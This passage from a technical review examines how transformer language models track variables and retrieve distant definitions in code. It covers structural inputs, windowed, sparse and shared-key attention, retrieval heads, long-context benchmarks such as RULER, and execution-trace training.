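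- Tiftikci, Sharifloo and Mezini (2026), in *Deep Graph-Language Fusion for Structure-Aware Code Generation*, add the output of a separate graph network to the model's hidden states.

| What the researchers added | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Python problems solved | 43.9% | 63.4% |
| Grammar rules | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Python problems solved | 50.6% | 63.4% |
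| Control and data flow, on top of a syntax tree | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Code translation | 84.0% | 89.1% |
| Graph features | GraphCodeBERT | Java methods reproduced exactly | 13.7% | 20.0% |

Grammar rules gave the largest gain, and the models in each comparison had the same additional training data. Fewer syntax errors can't explain the gain, because the ordinary versions almost never made any. Liang and colleagues found that small changes to a program's tokens often cause larger changes in its sequence of rules, which may make the small changes easier for a model to detect. If so, the gain would come from clearer input rather than better long-range attention.

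The evidence on data flow is harder to interpret. In the model with 32 graph tokens, even text more than 740 tokens into the input attended strongly to these tokens. The paper suggests that they help resolve long-range dependencies. But tokens that receive steady attention from everywhere could also be attention sinks, especially if they come first. Replacing the graph tokens with those for a different program would show whether their content matters.

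GraphCodeBERT's improvement in the last row is surprising, since it had already been trained on data flow. Tiftikci and colleagues ran each experiment only once, with models of at most 285 million parameters. They also seem to have built the test graphs from finished programs and hidden the parts not yet written. If the remaining graph still revealed what kind of statement came next, the model had a hint it would lack in normal use. Adding a second layer to the graph network, which brings in information from two links away, lowered the nine models' average on a measure of textual overlap from more than 50 to less than 30, below the 39 they averaged without any graph.

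Extra tokens can also help a model even when they carry no meaning. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, tested this with English text and brackets that mark its phrases. With one billion parameters, the best model with brackets averaged 55.9% on 11 tasks, and a model without them averaged 53.2%. But a model with two meaningless "pause" tokens after every ordinary token reached 55.8%. The brackets kept an advantage only on grammar tests, with 89.0% against 86.6% on one of them. Grammar rules and variable nodes also lengthen the input, so part of their benefit may come from the additional computation.

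Supplying program structure can therefore still improve models of up to 7 billion parameters. This doesn't prove that ordinary attention fails to recover the same relations, because a model that receives them in its input could also improve by using more of its layers for other work.

### Windows, selected tokens and hybrids

Designers of large models more often change attention to save computation. In a text of 100,000 tokens, an attention head with a causal mask compares about five billion pairs of tokens.

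With a sliding window, each token can attend only to a fixed number of tokens before it. A window of 1,000 reduces the five billion pairs to about 100 million. It also makes nearby lookups easier, because attention has to pick out the right token from at most about a thousand. However, a token cannot attend directly to a definition 3,000 tokens back, so the definition's value has to pass through tokens in between, which takes at least three layers.

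Relaying a value through intermediate tokens is harder than looking it up directly. When the last `x` attends directly to the `7`, its query determines what it retrieves. A token halfway between them has no information about which variable a later line will use, so the heads there have to pass on every value that might be needed, but the residual stream has room for only some of them. A recurrent network has the same difficulty.

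Learned sparse attention lets a head attend to distant tokens. A less compute-intensive step first selects a limited number of earlier tokens or blocks, and the head attends only to those. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) describes an early version, the Routing Transformer, which clusters tokens by content. For the two-head variable lookup, the selection has to use hidden states, because the `7` matches `x` only after an earlier head has copied the name to the `7`'s position. If the selection misses the `7`, the `7` gets an attention weight of exactly zero and the head can't retrieve it.

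Hybrid models keep full attention in a few layers and use windows or a recurrent network in the rest. This design suits a single variable lookup, because the first head looks back only two tokens, which a window can cover, and only the second head needs full attention. Chains of assignments are harder. A 32-layer model with full attention in every eighth layer has four such layers. If each assignment is too far from the next for a window, these layers can follow four hops at one per layer, or eight by doubling. With full attention throughout, the model could follow 31 hops even at one per layer.

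These are limits on what the designs make possible, and trained models may do worse or find other methods. In a survey, Singh rates 21 designs for how well they can represent complex relations between tokens. Full attention gets 10 out of 10, and Longformer, which combines windows with a few tokens that attend everywhere, gets 7. But the ratings are one person's judgement of each design in general, not of its performance on variable tracking. When Singh randomly shifted the scores by up to one point, a method's rank changed by more than one place about two thirds of the time.

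Wang and colleagues test restricted attention more directly, although on English text of at most about 2,000 tokens. In the strictest version, a special token at the end of each phrase attends only to the parts of that phrase. Later tokens can attend to this summary token but not to the words inside the phrase. The equivalent in code would be to hide the body of every finished function and leave only a summary vector. All four models in the table have about 500 million parameters and read the same sequence of words and brackets.

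| Attention | Summarisation score | Perplexity | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal attention | 23.6 | 13.9 | 83.7% |
| Phrase summaries, earlier words still available | 22.1 | 14.0 | 83.2% |
| Phrase summaries, earlier words hidden | 20.7 | 15.5 | 83.3% |
| Half the heads ordinary, half with words hidden | 23.3 | 13.8 | 83.4% |

Hiding the earlier words did the most damage on tasks that need details from elsewhere in a document, and hardly affected the grammar test, which uses single sentences. About half of the loss in summarisation remained when the words were available again, so the restricted summary tokens must also do some harm. Nearly all of the loss disappeared when only half the heads were restricted. This fits the idea behind hybrids, that a model needs direct access to distant tokens in only some of its heads, but Wang and colleagues mixed restricted and unrestricted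 heads within layers rather than mixing whole layers.

A similar comparison on code would still not show what the heads do. Suppose only 5% of the items in a completion test depend on a distant definition. A model that could never retrieve those definitions would lose at most five points, and fewer if it guessed some answers from nearby uses of the variable. A model with sliding windows could also match an ordinary model's score by relaying values, which requires different heads. A lower score could mean only that the new design learns more slowly.

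As with the pruning experiments by Voita and colleagues, training a model without a component shows whether the task requires it, but not whether ordinary models use it. To identify the heads, researchers would have to vary only the distance to the definition, then patch heads in both models.

### Shared keys and values

Another common change is grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six query heads share each set. The model stores fewer vectors for earlier tokens, and every head can still attend to the whole text.

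*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that this design concentrates circuits in fewer heads. Venkatesh compared Qwen2.5 with Pythia, whose heads each have their own keys and values, by removing heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table shows how many removals this took.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
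|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient of a gift | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction on random tokens | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

The choice of what to count may explain much of this difference. Venkatesh notes that removing one set of keys and values disrupts every query head that shares it. If each removal in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables six query heads, then six removals disable 36, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The induction circuit would then be no more concentrated in Qwen than in Pythia. Only the gap in factual recall is too large to explain this way.

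General damage to the model could also explain that gap. In both Qwen models in the table, the most important head for recalling facts and for naming the recipient is in the first layer. Everything later in the model depends on this layer, so removing part of it could disrupt more than the task being tested. As a control, Venkatesh removed heads from other layers, which did no harm. But in Xu's study, removing random first-layer heads seriously damaged OLMo, so the control heads should come from the same layer as the head being tested.

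The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and none of the tasks involved code. Query heads also share keys and values in the Gemma and Llama models that Oh and Demberg studied, yet those models' circuits for swapped boxes contained dozens of query heads. That count isn't directly comparable, because keeping a task working usually takes more heads than breaking it, but it does show that sharing keys and values doesn't reduce every circuit to one or two heads. A fair test would be to train two models that differ only in whether query heads share keys and values, then count the query heads in each model's circuit.

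## How models perform when definitions are far away

Researchers can run behavioural tests without access to a model's attention heads. They can move a definition further from its use, add similar definitions as distractors, or lengthen the chain between the definition and its use, then check whether the model still answers correctly. If the model fails beyond a certain distance, it has no lookup that works reliably at that distance. If it still answers correctly, it may have attended directly to the definition, relayed the value through other tokens, or guessed from familiar code.

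### A variable-tracking test

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, introduced a set of 13 tasks for long texts, one of which is variable tracking. They scatter assignments through filler text and ask which variables share a value. An item looks like this, with nearly all the filler removed:

```
The grass is green. The sky is blue.
VAR KQ = 12345
VAR TB = 54321
The sun is yellow.
VAR MZ = KQ
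VAR WD = TB
VAR RP = MZ
Find all variables that are assigned the value 12345.
```

The answer is `KQ`, `MZ` and `RP`. `TB` and `WD` form a distractor chain. A researcher can add hops, chains or filler independently.

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. As the inputs grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the average score across all 13 tasks fell from 96.6% to 81.2% for GPT-4 and from 96.5% to 66.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only about two points. They examined variable tracking more closely in Yi-34B and found that adding hops or chains lowered its accuracy considerably. Its wrong answers included empty responses and variables from the wrong chain.

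A high score on this task is weaker evidence that a model can follow long chains than it seems, because the model writes the names one at a time and each lookup covers only one hop. Once it has written `KQ`, it can look for the line with `KQ` on the right of the equals sign and copy `MZ`, then repeat the step to find `RP`. The scoring also checks only whether the right names are present, so a model that listed every variable would pass. No variable changes its value, so the model can't mistakenly retrieve an old one.

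The task is still in use. *TrajLong* (2026) includes it in tests of models partway through training. Newer models have long overtaken those of 2024, but developers don't seem to publish variable-tracking scores for the strongest models of 2026.

### Following function calls through a file

Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, built a similar test from Python functions. In the two-step version, the model has to complete the last line of a program like this one:

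```python
def value():
    return "xdfgew"

def key():
    return value()

assert key() ==
```

The real prompts contain up to 8,000 tokens of unrelated functions, up to five distractor functions of the same form, and random names and strings, so the model can't answer from memory. It also can't write out the steps first, because its answer has to start with a quotation mark.

Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and distractors lowered it further on the harder versions. When prompts included distractors, about a fifth of the wrong answers were strings that a distractor function returned, so the model had often found the right kind of line but in the wrong function.

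Two of the models, StarCoder2-7B and Mistral-7B, use sliding windows of 4,096 tokens. In prompts of 8,000 tokens, neither could do even the one-step task when the function was more than about 4,000 tokens back, although their layers could in principle have relayed the string. Assogba and Ren then changed Mistral's window without retraining the model. With a window of 2,048 tokens, the failures began at a shorter distance. With 8,192, accuracy still declined for distant functions but no longer fell to zero. Because only the window changed, this is good evidence that Mistral retrieves such strings by attending to them directly. However, a string of ten random letters is hard to relay, and the layers might relay a single digit more reliably.

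The order of the functions mattered too. Python allows `key` to come before `value` in the file, as long as both exist when the program calls `key`. In most conditions this order lowered accuracy, by as much as 44.9% in StarCoderBase-7B and 12.3% in GPT-4o. The causal mask may explain the drop. If `value` comes first, a head can bring its string to `key` while the model reads the file, much as the small model that Wu, Geiger and Millière trained passes a number forward along a chain. If `key` comes first, the string isn't available yet, and the model has to connect the two functions later. The drop suggests that models make some of these connections as they read, but it doesn't show how much they do then, since GPT-4o kept most of its ability even where its loss was largest.

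### Finding a line and computing with it

A model may find a distant line of code and still fail to work out what it does. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities separately. They placed a short function at 11 positions among 20 to 80 unrelated functions, about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in total. They asked the model to reproduce the function word for word in one test and to predict the function's output in the others.

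One prediction test, SemTrace, uses functions whose results are hard to guess. Each function fills a list with lines such as `arr[0] = x - 43` and `arr[2] = x - 65`, in random order. The other test uses functions from CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python programs.

The six strongest models reproduced functions with more than 95% accuracy at every position, but their predictions were much worse when the function was near the middle of the text. The median drop in accuracy from each model's best position reached 53% on CRUXEval and 93% on SemTrace. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B's accuracy on SemTrace fell by 53 percentage points, a 91% relative drop.

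A model can reproduce a function by copying one token and using it to find the next, as an induction head does, but to predict a list directly, it has to combine `x` with the number on the right line for every entry. The reproduction test also put a unique six-digit key in front of each line, so attention heads could locate the line by exact match. Some of the gap may therefore come from the less distinctive targets in the prediction tests, and not only from the computation.

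GPT-4.1 was almost perfect on SemTrace wherever the function appeared in the text. Štorek and colleagues suspected that it had memorised two-digit arithmetic, so they tested longer numbers. With four digits, accuracy fell by up to 31 points when the function was in the middle of the text. They conclude that the original result reflects memorised arithmetic instead of an understanding of the code. But the result shows more than memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answer to 81 − 43 still has to find the 43, subtract it from `x` and put the result in the right place. GPT-4.1 could evidently do this across 16,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell only when the arithmetic became harder.

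In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) made the relevant information as easy to find as possible by putting it all at the start and the question at the end, with filler in between. One task gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. With about 7,000 tokens of essays as filler, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 96% to less than half that, although its score for reciting the information exactly fell by only about 8 points. Larger models performed better. GPT-4o and Gemini stayed at 100% on this task with 30,000 spaces as filler.

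Two further experiments test explanations based on attention. When Du and colleagues masked the filler so that no head could attend to it, accuracy still fell. Only distance still differed, so competition from irrelevant tokens can't be the only cause. When they instead moved the relevant information next to the question, accuracy fell again, so distance can't be the only cause either. In one of their examples, a model given 25,000 spaces wrote that `x2` equals 100 and then, three lines later, that it did not have the value of `x2`, even though it no longer needed to look back at the original definition.

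### Retrieval heads

Most of these tests don't show which attention heads retrieve the distant information. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*.

1. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that the needle answers.
2. For each token the model wrote, they checked where each head put its largest attention weight.
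3. A head scored a hit if that weight fell on a token in the needle and the model was writing the same token.
4. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it hit, averaged over about 600 tests.

A head that hits nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu, Wang and colleagues called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1. In every model they examined, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% never scored a hit. Models that were trained further, for example on longer texts, largely kept the same retrieval heads.

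Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50%. Removing 50 random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest heads were removed, models often still recalled part of the needle, which suggests the weaker heads partly compensate. When more were removed, the models produced fluent but invented answers. In Mistral-7B, removing retrieval heads also impaired written reasoning but hardly affected answers the model gave immediately from its own knowledge.

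The definition fits variable lookup only in part. Suppose a program sets `x = 7` and ends with `print(x)`. A head that attends to the `7` while the model predicts the output gets credit, because the model outputs 7. If the program ends with `print(x + 1)`, the head may attend to the `7` in the same way, but it gets no credit because the model outputs 8. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) likewise objects that the score can miss heads that retrieve information without copying it. *DySCO* (2026) adopts an alternative score that measures how much attention a head directs from the question to the relevant text, which would give the head credit in both programs.

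Later experiments also support the importance of such heads, though less consistently. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained models to prefer their normal answers to those they gave with the retrieval heads removed. At 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on a set of long-text tasks from 46.4 to 48.7. Removing random heads instead raised it to 47.0. For Qwen3-8B, removing random heads led to a slightly higher score than removing retrieval heads (45.9 against 45.6). Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to retrieval being spread over more heads in Qwen.

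*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest extension to structured text. Each prompt contains a record with a website's name and its numerical address, and the model has to copy one of the two. In each of five models, between one and nine heads passed a series of tests, one of which required that removing the head hurt performance on this task more than on several control questions. The record resembles an assignment in a program, but the prompts are short and contain no other records that the model could confuse it with.

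*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "retrieval heads" in another sense, for heads that match an abstract symbol with its earlier occurrences and fetch the token that the symbol stands for. It compares this to following a pointer in a program. This is closer to looking up a variable, but the model forms these symbols internally to represent abstract patterns. No published study seems to have ranked heads by how well they retrieve the values of variables in long programs and then removed those heads.

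### Writing down intermediate values

The following program assigns `a` twice and prints 14:

```python
a = 5
b = a + 2
a = b * 3
print(a - b)
```

A model that answers immediately has to work through every assignment in a single pass through its layers, which limits how many hops it can follow. If it writes the values down as it goes, later steps can attend to those tokens.

| Line | What the model looks up | What it writes |
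|---|---|---|
| `a = 5` | the 5 in this line | a is 5 |
| `b = a + 2` | the latest `a` | a is 5, b is 7 |
| `a = b * 3` | the latest `b` | a is 21, b is 7 |
| `print(a - b)` | the latest `a` and `b` | 14 |

No step needs more than one hop, however long the program is. A variable's current value is also always the most recent one in the text, even after a loop or a branch. Choosing the right line to run next and finding the latest value among the older ones remain hard.

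In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model, partly on records of more than 120 million Python functions as they ran. The records list the local variables before and after each line. The team compared four ways of predicting outputs on CRUXEval, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

| Method | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
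|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Return value only, in the format of a trace | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Full trace, line by line | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Written reasoning in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

The second and third rows use the same format but differ in whether the model writes the steps, so writing the steps accounts for a gain of about 30 points. Written reasoning beat the traces only after reinforcement learning, and it took an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for the traces. Written reasoning also lets a model skip routine steps or check its work, while a trace does not.

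Adding the records to the training data of a smaller version of the model raised its accuracy at predicting output without written steps from 44.6% to 73.9%. The share of real software bugs it could repair barely changed (18.6% before, 18.4% after), so better prediction of what short functions do doesn't automatically help with large codebases.

CWM's traces replace a variable's value with an ellipsis if it hasn't changed since the previous step, so finding the value of a variable that has stayed the same for fifty steps requires a lookup fifty steps back. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested CWM on long runs of programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps grew. But when the researchers supplied the correct line of code at each step, CWM was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps. Most failures came from writing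 down the wrong line rather than updating the variables wrongly. The paper credits the complete states in the traces at each step, which reduce a long computation to a series of small updates.

The same principle helps with ordinary text. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant passages, then answer from a short prompt containing only those passages, which improved its results on RULER by up to 4%. The model retrieves over a long distance when it recites, then reasons over a short one. Attention heads still have to retrieve each item. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that work through long lists in writing. Removing the heads that retrieve the next item impaired this more than removing the same number of other heads from the same layers, a kind of control that also mattered in Xu's experiments.

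A neural debugger skips steps. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a program's state after ordinary debugger commands, such as running to the end of a function or to a chosen line. The model has to work out the result of all the lines in between without writing down their states. Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands, and scored 83.2% on CRUXEval's output predictions. Models can thus learn to compress several steps into one, but an average over jumps of different lengths doesn't show how many, because a jump can cover two lines or two hundred.

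### Longer programs and longer runs

CRUXEval's functions are short, so they test chains of computation more than distance. LoCoDiff, a 2025 benchmark that the CWM team also used, is closer to real programming work. The model receives the history of all changes to a file and must produce the final version. A line that programmers have edited five times is like a variable with five assignments, since only the last edit counts and the older ones remain in the text as distractors. Every model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse on longer histories. CWM, which uses sliding windows in some of its layers, performed about as well as those two, while Claude Sonnet 4 performed clearly better.

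*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a program can violate a stated property. One model without special training recognised 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines but only 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Its accuracy on programs without a violation stayed fairly stable, so it seems to have answered "no violation" more often as programs got longer. Training on records of faulty runs and allowing written reasoning raised the two figures to 91.7% and 57.1%, but the model still recognised fewer violations in the longer programs.

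Even the best results fall when programs run for longer. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tested models on the same program with a small and a large input. The strongest setting predicted 93.0% of final outputs correctly for short runs and 77.0% for long ones. Its accuracy was below 66% when it had to give the values of variables at a particular moment, such as just before the 502nd pass through a loop. Final outputs may be easier to predict because a model that recognises the algorithm can calculate the result without following the run, but giving several values exactly is also a stricter task than giving one. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as run length, the total amount of information to track did not help explain the errors, so this benchmark offers no simple evidence of an overloaded memory.

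### Rewriting code without changing its meaning

If a model follows the data flow, renaming a variable throughout a program should not affect its answer. The function-call test by Assogba and Ren partially checks this, because its names are random strings such as `zcxjdz_309521_xcdgfp`, which tokenizers split into many pieces. Several models still retrieved the right string, so they can match names that have no meaning. But every prompt used such names, so the results don't show how much they lowered accuracy. Neutral names had little effect on the accuracy of probes that Vasson and colleagues trained to recognise what a variable does, though this doesn't show how renaming affects the model's own answers.

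Removing lines is the opposite test, because the answer should change. Štorek and colleagues deleted lines from CRUXEval functions in every possible combination and scored each answer against the original function's output. A Python interpreter's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points after one deletion and was close to zero once more than a fifth of the lines were gone. With half the lines missing, the models still kept about 40% of their accuracy in predicting outputs, so they must have filled the gaps with patterns learned from similar code. The test did not include CWM, but any CRUXEval score may partly reflect such guessing, which requires no lookup.

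Changing a program's structure, such as by unrolling a loop, can change a model's predictions even when the program's result stays the same. Unrolling turns a loop that adds 2 to `t` three times into three lines that each add 2. Chen and colleagues, who measured how long an answer is present in a model's hidden states before the model can use it, also compared loops with unrolled versions of the same code. They cite a 2025 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which unrolling loops lowered accuracy more than any other rewrite tested.

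A model that gets only one version right may still be following the data flow. Both versions produce the same values, but the model has to look them up differently, because the loop contains one update to apply three times and the unrolled code contains three updates to apply in order. Chen and colleagues found that the right answer became readable in the hidden states at about the same layer for both versions, but that the versions diverged afterwards, as the answer developed into a form the model could use. In programs with two variables, they traced the difference in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to the late feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. At least in that model, unrolling the loop seems to have affected what happened after attention had brought the information together.
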